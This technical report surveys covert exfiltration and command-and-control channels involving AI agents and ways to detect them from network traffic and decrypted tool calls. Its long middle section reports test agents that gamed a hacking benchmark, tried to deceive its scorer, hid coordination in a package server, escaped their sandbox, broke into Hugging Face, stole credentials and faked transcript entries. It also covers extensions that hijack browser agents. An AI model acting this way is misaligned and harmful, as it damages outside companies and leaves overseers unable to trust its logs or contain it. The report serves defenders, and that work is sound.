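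Agents can also combine sources that reveal little separately. A calendar entry labeled only "appointment, 3 pm" and a receipt from a specialist clinic may together reveal an illness. Shen and colleagues call this privacy inversion. They add that many network data loss prevention systems do not inspect JSON-RPC, the message format MCP uses, and may therefore miss data moving between an agent and its remote tools.

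Microsoft saw AI-driven browsers download the fake sidebar extensions without their users' explicit approval, apparently because the names and descriptions were convincing. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, September 2026) reports a demonstration in which a malicious extension could manipulate the AI agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. Such an extension would not have to wait for the user to type something worth stealing.

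Repair takes longer on an agent because the cause may be in several places. Matsuoka advises the operator to restore clean copies of the memory and startup files, remove any malicious skill or plugin, rebuild the runtime and replace every credential the agent could reach. Replacing the model does not remove a rule stored in memory. The operator also needs to know when the channel opened, because the attacker may have everything the agent handled after that date.

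### When a single theft does more harm

Continuous exfiltration is worse when the newest data is the most valuable, such as current access tokens or each day's messages during a negotiation. A single theft can be worse when the data keeps its value and the victim cannot change it. A hospital can replace a stolen password, but not its patients' medical histories. Source code and AI model weights also remain useful to a thief for a long time.

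Slow channels are poorly suited to stealing large files. At 2.4 MB a day, the 1 GB file in Darktrace's test would have taken about 417 days to leave the network. An attacker who wants a large archive has to either send it faster and risk a volume alert or keep all five conditions in place for more than a year.

A single theft also gives the defender no time to limit the loss. A defender who finds a continuous channel in its second week can close it and protect the data that would have left in the third. In Rall and colleagues' test, the secret left in one web request. A thief who obtains the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can empty the wallet in minutes, and discovering the theft an hour later does not recover the money.

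An attacker with lasting access can take the archive first and then keep taking new data. An investigator who finds one large upload therefore has to check whether the channel that carried it is still open.

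## The July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran their own command-and-control (C2) channels over ordinary web services, and no human attacker directed them.

No other case of this kind has such detailed records. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), and OpenAI published a long incident report in August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three researchers worked for METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI.

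### The evaluation

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether an agent can exploit a known weakness in a program. An agent proves success by retrieving a secret string called a flag. In *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, Hatagale traces the benchmark to a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability, so it switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking work in its products and left out its usual system prompts. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

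Each agent had a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. The only server it could reach was a package server, OpenAI's own copy of a product called Artifactory, which downloaded software from the internet on the agents' behalf.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from that group. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. However, they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained each flag, so they looked for ways to deceive it. They searched for information about the scorer, which led them to Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the agents had no need to deceive it.

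Hugging Face describes the intrusion as an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' reasoning, conclude that the stronger motive was to learn how the scorer worked.

### A message board inside the package server

The agents were supposed to work separately, but they all used the same package server. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a missing file and left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board.

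OpenAI wiped this board when it rebuilt the server in early July. By 8 July, agents had made another one, using directory names as messages. An agent posted a message by creating a directory on the server and read messages by listing the directories already there. Agents began their messages with "zz" to put them at the top of a list in reverse alphabetical order. They also shared files by splitting them into hundreds or thousands of pieces, each stored as a directory name.

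By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over this board, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents became coordinators. One sent hundreds of assignments, which the recipients often divided and passed on to others.

The board also made the attack persistent. An agent's run ended when its budget ran out or its process stopped, but its discoveries and any passwords it had posted stayed on the server for the next agent. Stopping individual agents would not have removed this information.

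A firewall at the edge of OpenAI's network could not have detected the board, because the messages never left the network. A monitor inside the network would have recorded agents contacting a server they had permission to use, though far more often than package downloads required. The server's records contained the messages, mostly in abbreviated English in capital letters.

### Relays and dead drops on public services

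The agents exploited flaws in the package server to make it send requests to outside addresses for them. These requests therefore reached the firewall from a machine with permission to use the internet. The agents then took over a test application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, and used it as a base outside OpenAI.

On 11 July the agents began running commands on the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face. One agent built a small control program for these servers, which used a public dataset on Hugging Face as a dead drop. Every five seconds, the program fetched a file of commands from the dataset, ran any new ones and uploaded the results to the same dataset, where the agents read them.

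The traffic went to Hugging Face's own site, so the destination looked harmless, as with other relays. The frequent polling was more conspicuous. Agents ran commands on 41 of these servers, though they did not necessarily use this program on each.

The agents also used other public services. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, they ran their main command queue through a service that records incoming web requests, using more than a hundred disposable addresses. They kept programs on text-sharing and file-sharing sites and sent traffic through an open proxy hosted on Hugging Face. Hatagale points out that the same message format worked over all these services, so closing one would not have stopped the agents from communicating.

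Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a September study of the public evidence, reports that agents also sent data out in DNS requests. A defender who monitors only web traffic would miss these requests.

During the incident, the security company HiddenLayer found two public repositories on Hugging Face that the agents were using as dead drops. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) catalogues 544 objects from them, 510 of which the company retrieved. The objects include stolen files, command output and four separate C2 implementations. The uploads span 8 hours and 36 minutes on 11 and 12 July, about 8% of the campaign, so the agents may have built other C2 implementations.

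HiddenLayer describes the operation as extremely noisy. The agents wrote the same login procedure at least three times instead of reusing it, and ran one exploit against six copies of a service within six minutes. Their channels also interfered with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reproduces a message in which one agent wrote that another's C2 traffic was blocking its queue and that requests to pause had gone unanswered.

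In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute found that a model had used a public tunnelling service during an evaluation. Such a service relays traffic between a machine behind a firewall and the internet over a connection that the machine opens, so the firewall may detect only an outgoing connection to a legitimate company.

### The scale of the attack

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, mostly from logs on the Modal sandbox. noze gives the daily figures:

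| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's sandbox and setting up C2 |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face's systems and spreading |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Exfiltration, persistence and clean-up |

Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. Hatagale counts 56 that involved exfiltration, or about 0.3%. A detector that looked for failed attempts would have had thousands of events to find, far more than one that looked only for outgoing stolen data.

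The agents gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. According to the company's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym or a related benchmark, CyberGym.

### Warnings at OpenAI before the attack

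OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before July. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission. The Hugging Face attack later depended on both abilities, but the company did not yet understand what they meant for containment.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something in the research network was scanning for open ports. The responders correctly traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation. They also found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.

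The agents' activity then overloaded the package server, which failed on 4 July. Responders found an unauthorised user account, unfamiliar plug-ins that could run commands, and changed settings. They took the server offline, fixed the flaw that had given agents administrator access, and removed the password all the agents shared. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realise that the message board existed or how important it was. The evaluations resumed on 7 July.

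The repairs fixed a software flaw, but the agents could still communicate and create directories on the new server, and they soon found other flaws that gave them internet access. The new server rejected three early attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July, but another attempt succeeded about 35 hours later. Even three rejected requests were worth investigating on a server that agents had just used to escape, although such requests can be innocent mistakes.

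Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on warnings. That seems right for 27 June, when the responders had identified the board and the route out. The failure in May is harder to judge. A team saw the agent then, but the published accounts do not show how much that team understood or whom it told.

### What Hugging Face's monitoring flagged

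Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security alerts. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this system with finding the intrusion by connecting several suspicious signals.

Later summaries of the company's timeline describe the detection as less successful. noze reports that several security tools produced signals but nothing combined them into a clear picture during the attack. Hatagale instead reports that the system combined them but did not raise the alert's priority or page the on-call team. In both accounts, nobody treated the signals as urgent soon enough.

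The timing made this worse, because the agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server on a Saturday, at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Their last recorded action came almost 58 hours later, at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the company had cut off access. They took less than 13 hours to get from running commands on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of servers managed together), so even a response on Sunday morning would have been too late to prevent that. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

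The company's response was only part of what slowed the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 UTC on Sunday, 12 July. The researchers don't know why, but suspect that some outside process ended the runs. If the agents had kept running, Hugging Face might have faced a much larger attack that day.

When the company cut access, some of the remaining agents did not recognise what had happened. One attributed the errors to an overloaded service and decided to wait. A defender who blocks a channel may therefore still see agents trying to use it, and these attempts can help identify other compromised machines.

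Hugging Face also used AI to work out what the agents had done. It first tried commercial models, but their safety rules blocked requests that contained real attack commands. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. The agents had compressed and encrypted much of their data, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. GLM-5.2 helped recover the encryption key from the logs, which let the company find the rest.

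### The alert of 19 July

OpenAI learned of its role indirectly, after its monitoring tool flagged unusual calls to the service that manages accounts and permissions at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. The calls used the package server's identities and came from agents that were now attacking OpenAI's own research systems. The alert came almost six days after the last recorded action at Hugging Face, and neither the message board nor the public dead drops had triggered it.

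The agents kept working while OpenAI investigated. By 14:43 they had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI began stopping the evaluations at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account, and OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that this request revealed the connection, because Hugging Face had already cancelled credentials from the same set. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server during its own investigation. As with SesameOp, each company held part of the evidence, and they found the explanation by comparing it.

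### Network traffic, logs and reasoning

Each kind of record would have revealed something different:

| Activity | Network traffic | System logs | Models' reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board | Unusually heavy use of a permitted server | The messages, as directory names | The decision to use the names to communicate |
| Internet access | The package server contacting unusual sites | Requests for outside addresses | Plans to get around the restriction |
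| Control of Hugging Face's servers | Frequent, regular requests and uploads | The control program and its commands | The purpose of each command |
| Use of stolen credentials | Connections from unfamiliar machines | New administrator accounts and unusual permission requests | Where the agents found the credentials |

Network traffic could have revealed a problem at both companies, but the cause would have been hard to identify from traffic alone. Heavy use of a package server might have come from a faulty installation script, and regular requests from a data-processing server might have been a routine job. Logs would have settled both questions. For example, they would have shown the creation of directories whose names contained requests for help, which few installation scripts would create.

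The agents were most explicit in their reasoning. Before one agent posted the first message on the July board, its reasoning included the line "Could communicate via cache names!" Another agent noted that using a leaked credential against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". Hugging Face could not see this reasoning during the attack. OpenAI could, but it had concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding work instead of research evaluations.

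OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible given how openly the agents described their plans. However, OpenAI improved the monitor using lessons from the incident, so the estimate doesn't show how well the monitor would catch an unfamiliar attack or how often it would flag harmless work. A correct warning also achieves little if the people who receive it let the activity continue, as happened with the alert of 27 June.

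Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of the agents' transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. The agents had learned to make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. OpenAI maintains that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs used by its graders and monitors, which is hard to reconcile with this finding. The false entries were small tests, and the preparations for them remained visible. Even so, a defender should compare an agent's transcript with records that the agent cannot change, such as those from a separate firewall.

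### How far the case applies to hijacked agents

The compromised machines at Hugging Face were ordinary servers running a script, and OpenAI's agents sent them commands. In that part of the attack, AI replaced the human operator of a conventional C2 channel. No outsider took over the agents. The closest parallel to a hijacked agent is on OpenAI's side, where agents inside the company's network opened channels it had not approved. A firewall there would record much the same traffic if an outsider had written the agents' instructions.

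The message board offers some evidence that agents will follow instructions from an unauthorised source. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI cites the exchange as an example of how one agent can draw another into behaviour that its developers did not intend. But the agents on the board mostly ran on the same model and shared the aim of passing the test, so an outsider's instructions might have had less effect.

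The lack of safeguards also limits the comparison. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the system prompt and software from Codex, its coding product, the tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall to less than 1% of the original level. These preliminary experiments tested whether agents would misbehave on their own, not whether they would resist prompt injection. OpenAI had also launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing budget to run for days, while someone who hijacks a single office assistant would have far fewer resources.

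An outside attacker would probably also be quieter. OpenAI's agents tried to deceive an automated scorer but made little effort to hide from people. They scanned networks, overloaded a server and left stolen credentials in public repositories, yet they were still inside Hugging Face for more than two days. An attacker who wanted to stay for months could use the same public services and limit check-ins to one every few hours.

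## Detecting channels from connection timing, volume and destination

A firewall can record the timing, size and destination of an agent's connections without decrypting them. These records can reveal a channel because a compromised machine has to keep contacting its attacker, and programs usually do this more regularly than people browse the web. But an AI agent is also a program, so much of its harmless traffic is regular too, which makes a channel harder to distinguish.

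### Measuring how regular the check-ins are

Suppose a machine connects to the same server at times *t₁*, *t₂*, *t₃* and so on. The intervals between connections are *dᵢ* = *tᵢ₊₁* − *tᵢ*. The coefficient of variation is their standard deviation divided by their mean. This number has no units, so a defender can use it to compare check-ins that happen every minute with hourly ones.

Connections made at exactly equal intervals have a coefficient of variation of 0. If connections arrive at random at a steady average rate, the standard deviation of the intervals equals their mean, so the coefficient is 1.

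Malware often varies its timing to look less mechanical. Suppose it checks in every 1,800 seconds, varied uniformly by up to 10% either way. The intervals then lie between 1,620 and 1,980 seconds, a range of 360. The standard deviation of a uniform distribution is its range divided by √12:

360/√12 ≈ 104 seconds, and 104/1,800 ≈ 0.06

The check-ins are therefore still much closer to perfectly regular than to random. In general, varying the interval by up to a fraction *j* either way gives a coefficient of variation of *j*/√3. Even when *j* is 100%, so that waits range from zero to an hour, the coefficient is only 0.58.

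However, one unusual interval can ruin this measure. Suppose an infected laptop's connections are half an hour apart 31 times, then eight hours apart once because its owner closed the lid overnight. The mean interval rises to 2,644 seconds and the standard deviation to about 4,700. The coefficient is then about 1.8, which makes a nearly perfect beacon look less regular than random traffic.

### How RITA scores a beacon

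RITA, a free tool from the company Active Countermeasures, uses statistics that a few extreme values barely affect. It reads connection logs from Zeek, a network monitoring program. Sohail (2026), in *When Agents Look Like Beacons*, describes the two statistics that RITA calculates from the intervals between each pair of machines:

- Bowley skewness, (*Q₁* + *Q₃* − 2*Q₂*)/(*Q₃* − *Q₁*), where *Q₁*, *Q₂* and *Q₃* are the quartiles. It is 0 when the middle half of the intervals is symmetrical.
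- Median absolute deviation, the median distance of the intervals from their own median.

In the half-hour example, the quartiles are about 1,710, 1,800 and 1,890 seconds, which gives a skewness of 0 and a median absolute deviation of 90 seconds. The long gap while the laptop was asleep overnight would hardly change either figure.

RITA also measures how much connection sizes vary, and combines the results into a score from 0 to 1. In a sample capture from Active Countermeasures, one machine contacted a server 108,858 times, usually about a second apart and nearly always with the same amount of data. This pair scored 1. Another pair had only 25 connections, mostly 1,800 seconds apart, and scored 0.833. Active Countermeasures' *Threat Hunting Over the Network With Zeek and RITA* recommends prioritising scores above 0.80, but points out that beacons from clock synchronisation are usually harmless.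 Because the score measures regularity, a defender needs other evidence to establish malice.

### Frequency analysis

Another approach is to count the connections in each minute and search the resulting series for a repeating pattern. A Fourier transform breaks the series into waves of different frequencies, so a half-hourly check-in produces a peak at 48 cycles a day. Autocorrelation compares the series with a delayed copy of itself, so the same check-in produces a strong match at a delay of 30 minutes. Both methods can work even if the user also visits the same server, because those visits break up the intervals between connections but don't remove the repeating pattern.

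Random variation weakens the rhythm if the malware times each wait from its previous check-in, because the deviations add up. After *n* check-ins, their total has a standard deviation of 104√*n* seconds. After a day of 48 check-ins, that is about 12 minutes, so the peak spreads out.

Even before AI agents, defenders had to distinguish malicious beacons from legitimate regular traffic, such as programs checking for updates. In *BAYWATCH* (2016), Hu, Jang and colleagues searched more than 30 billion web proxy records, collected over five months from a company with over 130,000 devices. They looked for beacons at several time scales, then used an eight-step filter to remove legitimate ones. They reported that the method reliably exposed malicious beacons that other security tools could miss.

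A newer detector, described in Elastic's *Network Beaconing*, groups connections by machine and program. It looks for roughly regular intervals and for transfers of similar size. By default it runs every hour on the last six hours of traffic. A check-in every half hour appears about 12 times in that window, but malware such as ShadowPad, which sends data every eight hours, appears at most once. The default filters also exclude blocks of Microsoft addresses, which reduces false alarms but means the detector would miss a relay hosted at one of those addresses.

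### Error rates in recent studies

Studies of these detectors often report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alerts that are correct) with recall (the share of malicious cases found). A perfect detector scores 1. Many use Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing tool that attackers also use, because it can make its C2 traffic imitate visits to well-known websites.

*Striking Back At Cobalt* (Parssegny, Mazel and colleagues, 2025) trained detection models on NetFlow, a standard summary of each connection that many routers already produce. Mean F1 scores on laboratory traffic ranged from 0.78 to 1. Size was particularly informative, because a check-in that brings no command has a small, fixed size. On captures from real attacks, the models scored 0.99 on one that imitated a website in their training data, but did worse when the imitated website was missing from that data.

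Alageel and Maffeis (2025) argue in *Detecting APT Malware Command and Control over HTTP(S) Using Contextual Summaries* that regular timing alone is not enough to find attackers who want to stay hidden for months, because they keep their traffic light. Their system, EarlyCrow, also considers the age of the domain, connections made without first looking up a domain name, and what else the machine contacted. On malware it had not seen in training, it achieved an F1 score of about 0.93 and wrongly flagged 0.74% of harmless cases.

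*Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection* (Nguyen-Huu, Phan and Nguyen-An, September 2026) suggests treating such scores with caution. The researchers tested models on 17,577 TLS connections from 62 captures of real Cobalt Strike infections. The best model had an F1 score of 0.878, but labelling every connection malicious would have scored 0.711. When the researchers limited the false positive rate to 1%, that model found none of the C2 connections and another found 13.2%.

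The baseline was high because the researchers counted connections, and infected machines contact the same server repeatedly. C2 made up 55.1% of connections but only 4.2% of the distinct combinations of machine, server, port and capture. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues also showed how easily a study can overstate its results. One model's F1 score rose by 0.28 when they used the whole dataset, instead of the training data alone, to calculate how common each TLS fingerprint was.

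C2 is much rarer on a real network. Suppose 10,000 pairs of machine and server communicate in a day, and ten of them carry C2. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 100 harmless pairs. If it detected 13.2% of the C2 pairs, it would correctly flag only one or two. Such a detector can help analysts decide where to look, but it would be a poor basis for blocking connections automatically.

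The harmless traffic in the two Cobalt Strike studies did not come from AI agents. Sohail simulated agent traffic, using several patterns of MCP calls, along with ordinary browsing and C2. RITA scored every MCP pattern 0, and Sohail concludes that it cannot recognise agent traffic as anomalous. But the simulated C2 also scored 0, because RITA needs a minimum number of connections and the one-minute runs produced too few. The agent traffic may have scored 0 for the same reason. In one pattern, meant to resemble an agent that thinks between tool calls, the mean wait was about five seconds, which allows only about 12 calls in a minute.

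The intervals in that pattern have a coefficient of variation of about 0.53. If real agents behave similarly, their tool calls are about as regular as a check-in whose interval varies by up to 92% either way, and timing alone would do little to distinguish the two.

### Detecting a WebSocket channel

Sohail's fastest C2 pattern made about ten requests a second, but Zeek recorded fewer than 12 connections in a minute, probably because many requests shared a connection. A WebSocket may connect once and stay open all day, which leaves no intervals between connections for a timing test to measure.

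The simplest alternative is to sort connections by duration. Active Countermeasures' *Long Connections* describes an HTTPS connection that stayed open for 86,222 seconds (23.95 hours). RITA includes a similar search. If an attacker's connection drops and reconnects several times, totaling the time each machine spends connected to each server will still reveal it.

The way a monitoring tool records connections can hide a long one. Some tools write an entry only when the connection closes, so an open channel may not be in the log yet. Others split a long connection into several records. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues used software that started a new record after 1,800 seconds. A WebSocket that was busy all day would then appear as 48 half-hour records, which could look like regular polling in an interval test. The defender has to join these records before measuring duration or intervals.

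The ratio of bytes sent to bytes received can indicate a connection's purpose, because people browsing the web mostly receive data, while a machine leaking files mostly sends it. MITRE's *Detection of Web Protocol-Based C2 Over HTTP, HTTPS, or WebSockets* (2025) suggests an adjustable alert for traffic whose outbound volume exceeds inbound by at least 90%, a ratio of 1.9 or more.

The ratio of data sent to data received can change during an attack. Alageel and Maffeis examined the first 15 minutes of malware connections and found that about 71% of the samples linked to targeted attacks received roughly three times as much data as they sent. They suggest that attackers first send more tools to the victim's machine. Calculating the ratio for each hour is therefore better than calculating it over the whole connection, which could hide a later theft.

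Small packets can show what happens on a connection between larger transfers. Regular pings on an idle WebSocket are harmless, but interruptions to them can be informative. A small message from the server followed by a much larger upload would be consistent with a command and its result, whereas a live price feed would send most of its data to the client.

*Federated Detection of Open Charge Point Protocol 1.6 Cyberattacks* (2025) lists measurements of this kind for electric-vehicle chargers, which use WebSocket to communicate with their operators. The measurements include packets and bytes per second in each direction, and the number of ping, pong, close and data frames. If the connection is encrypted, an observer can still estimate the rates but can only guess the frame types from the size and timing of the frames.

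### Destination age, rarity and client fingerprints

The destination can make an ambiguous pattern much more suspicious. Active Countermeasures' *RITA* adjusts its severity rating based on when a server first appeared on the network and what share of the organisation's machines contact it. A server that appeared last week and communicates with only one laptop deserves more attention than one that everybody uses.

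An unfamiliar destination is weaker evidence of a channel when the client is an AI agent, because agents choose websites as they work. Continued contact is better evidence. An agent looking up trains may visit an unfamiliar railway site for a few minutes, but it has little reason to return every half hour throughout the night. A domain's age and rarity don't help detect channels through relay services, whose domains are old and popular.

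Elastic has alerts for AI programs that contact unusual domains, or that encode or split data before sending it. It recommends recording connections to well-known model providers as background only, because these connections are not suspicious by themselves.

A defender can also identify the kind of software that opened a connection. The JA3 fingerprint is a hash of fields in the unencrypted ClientHello, such as the ciphers and extensions the client supports. Its successor, JA4, sorts the extensions first, so the fingerprint stays the same if a program lists them in a different order. MITRE suggests looking for fingerprints that differ from those of known clients.

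Fingerprints usually identify a TLS library, not an individual program. The Python client in Sohail's test was recognisable as a script rather than a browser, but its fingerprint was not on a public list of malicious ones. A tool trojan would have the same fingerprint as the legitimate tool if both used the same library. The method works best on a machine that runs one agent and a few known tools, where a new fingerprint means something has changed.

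Fingerprints can also mislead a model trained on old attacks. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues found that one of their models relied most on JA3S, a fingerprint of the server's reply. Many of the JA3S values belonged to a single attack campaign and were useless for recognising others, and this model had the lowest F1 score of all the models tested. The researchers also simulated an attacker who could make both the fingerprints and the traffic patterns look harmless, which reduced the F1 scores of the three models they tested this way to about 0.07. They call this an upper limit on what an attacker could do, because nobody can copy harmless traffic perfectly while running a working channel.

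### Linking each connection to a program

Two programs can produce identical traffic for different reasons. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, call such programs behavioural twins. They write β(*p*) for the behaviour of a program *p*, such as the timing of its connections and the commands it runs, and ι(*p*) for the identity of the program and the services it contacts. If *a* and *b* are twins, then

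β(*a*) = β(*b*) but ι(*a*) ≠ ι(*b*)

Any detector that uses only β must classify both the same way, so it will either miss the one it is meant to detect or raise a false alarm on the other.

Canale and Soulis studied how to detect AI agents that employees run without approval, but the same argument applies to C2. They tested 12 simulated agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads on one Windows computer, with five repetitions. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every harmless workload that resembled an agent. The researchers' own detector, which also identified the destination service, flagged none of these and found every agent in most of the runs.

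The detector's results depended on when it scanned. If a provider shared its servers with other companies, the detector could identify the provider only during the one to five minutes that Windows kept a record of the name lookup. When an agent ran intermittently, only about one scan in three caught it. Continuous logging should do better. Canale and Soulis suggest Sysmon, a Windows monitoring tool that can record new processes, their network connections and the names they look up, though they did not test it.

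Microsoft's search for SesameOp totals each program's connections to OpenAI's API, which is a simple way to link connections to programs. If one program made 1,440 connections from a single server over 30 days, the average of 48 a day would suggest a check-in every half hour. The totals do not include exact times, so an analyst would have to measure the intervals in the original events to confirm this.

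Microsoft's search groups programs by file name, but malware can use a familiar name, and a name such as "python" or "node" may cover every tool an agent has. Also grouping by the file's location, the command that started the program and its parent process would separate many of these cases. The search covers only one provider, so a defender would need to repeat it for others.

Knowing the program is not enough if an attacker has taken control of it, as in Darktrace's test with Claude Code. Elastic advises against trusting everything an approved agent starts. It recommends keeping alerts for stolen credentials and unusual destinations on even when an approved coding assistant triggers them.

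### Healthy agents and the use of baselines

The main objection to these methods is that healthy agents also poll on schedules, hold long connections and upload large amounts of data. OpenClaw's heartbeat can call a model every 30 minutes, often more regularly than malware that varies its timing on purpose. An alert for regular connections would flag every agent that polls on a schedule like this.

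Alerts based on uploads have the same problem. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (2026) measured the traffic of several AI services. A personal assistant agent sent about 0.50 bytes over the internet for every byte it received. For a video analysis service, the ratio was about 300, because the user uploaded a video and received a short text. With a threshold of 1.9, MITRE's alert would flag the video service but not the assistant.

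Even among agents doing similar work, some sessions are unusually heavy on uploads. *Verifiable Agentic Traffic Class* (2026) reports a small simulation in which 6.7% of 60 agent sessions were upload-heavy, compared with none of the sessions that imitated people or bulk transfers. The exact share means little because the researchers designed the sessions, but the paper also cites Cisco figures that differ in the same direction, 9% against 0.5%.

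Many of these false alarms can be avoided with a baseline, which is a record of what a particular agent normally does. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) found that agents leave recognisable patterns in the volume and timing of their traffic. The study treats this as a privacy threat, but a defender can use the same patterns to notice when an agent's behaviour changes.

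| Sign of a channel | Harmless cause | What to check against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Regular connections | A heartbeat or scheduled job | Whether the owner set up a job with that interval and destination |
| A connection open for hours | MCP notifications or a hosted browser | Whether this agent uses the service, and whether the connection outlasts the task |
| More data sent than received | Long prompts or uploaded files | The usual ratio for that task and destination |
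| A new destination | Web research | Whether contact continues after the task ends |
| A new client fingerprint | A software update | Whether other machines changed at the same time |

Suppose an agent that files expense reports uploads an average of 5 MB a day, with a standard deviation of 1 MB. The 2.4 MB-a-day channel from the earlier volume example would raise the total to 7.4 MB, 2.4 standard deviations above average. For a coding agent that uploads an average of 200 MB a day with a standard deviation of 60 MB, the same channel would add only 0.04 standard deviations, too little to detect in the total. Separate baselines for each destination would help, unless the data went to the agent's model provider.

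Separate baselines for each task also help, but they require knowing which task the agent is doing, and traffic is an unreliable guide to that. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,114 agent runs covering 20 tasks in five categories. The best of 13 classifiers identified the category 72.7% of the time. Across all 13, the classifiers mistook 35.1% of the runs that assessed scientific evidence for general question answering, which involves much the same searching and reading. A defender should therefore identify the task from the agent's own records where possible, and use the network data to check whether the traffic fits.

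The classifiers also tried to identify runs in which the agent had a malicious task. All 13 were more than 90% accurate, but 189 of the 209 test runs were harmless, so calling every run harmless would have been 90.4% accurate. Seven of the classifiers found fewer than half of the 20 malicious runs. Four of them caught nearly all the attacks on websites, which produce distinctive traffic, but none of the runs in which the agent wrote malicious code or tried to get around a sandbox. Li and colleagues explain that the traffic from those runs looked much like that of ordinary programming. They did not test hijacked agents, but an attacker's order to copy a document could be just as hard to distinguish from a user's request to summarise it.

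A baseline can also be wrong from the start if the attacker was already present when the defender began recording, because it then includes the attacker's channel as normal traffic. Starting with a clean installation avoids this, but a new model or tool can suddenly change an agent's traffic, and the defender then has to decide whether to accept the new pattern. If the changed traffic goes to the agent's usual provider, the defender may need to know what the agent is sending, which timing, volume and destination do not show.

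## Detecting channels by decrypting traffic and examining tool calls

A defender who manages an agent's machine can use TLS interception to read its HTTPS traffic at a proxy. The content can reveal what timing and volume don't, such as whether a large upload to a model provider is a prompt or a stolen file. But a person or a program then has to judge thousands of tool calls, nearly all of them harmless.

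### How TLS interception works

TLS normally stops a machine between the client and the server from reading their traffic, because that machine cannot produce a certificate the client trusts. An interception proxy gets around this by acting as its own certificate authority (CA), a body whose signature makes a certificate valid. An administrator first sets the agent's machine to trust this CA. The documentation of mitmproxy, a free interception proxy, explains what happens next. Suppose the agent's browsing tool opens the railway site:

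1. The tool asks the proxy for a connection to the site.
2. The proxy answers that the connection is ready.
3. The tool begins a TLS handshake, and its ClientHello names the railway site.
4. The proxy pauses that handshake and opens its own TLS connection to the site.
5. The site sends its real certificate, and the proxy copies the host names from it.
6. The proxy puts those names in a new certificate, signs it with its own key and completes the handshake with the tool.
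7. The tool sends its request, encrypted with keys it shares with the proxy.
8. The proxy decrypts the request, records or checks it, encrypts it again and sends it to the site.

Replies return by the same route. If an administrator can't configure a tool to use the proxy, a router or firewall can redirect its connections there, but the tool still has to trust the CA. That can mean installing the CA's certificate several times on one machine. mitmproxy's *About Certificates* gives separate instructions for the operating system, Firefox and Java, and an agent may use all three.

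### What a decrypted tool call contains

In *How Cloudflare detects MCP traffic and helps secure it*, Gerstenhaber and Johnson describe a remote MCP call for the weather in Austin. After decryption, the proxy can read the server's address, the access token, the protocol version, the operation, the tool's name and the argument "Austin". The arguments are the most sensitive part because in other calls they may contain source code or customer data. The reply has the same ID as the request, so the defender can match each result to its call.

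Even finding the MCP calls takes some care, because the server's address may not contain "mcp". The protocol version header is strong evidence that a request uses MCP, but its absence is only weak evidence that the request doesn't, since older clients and custom transports may not send it.

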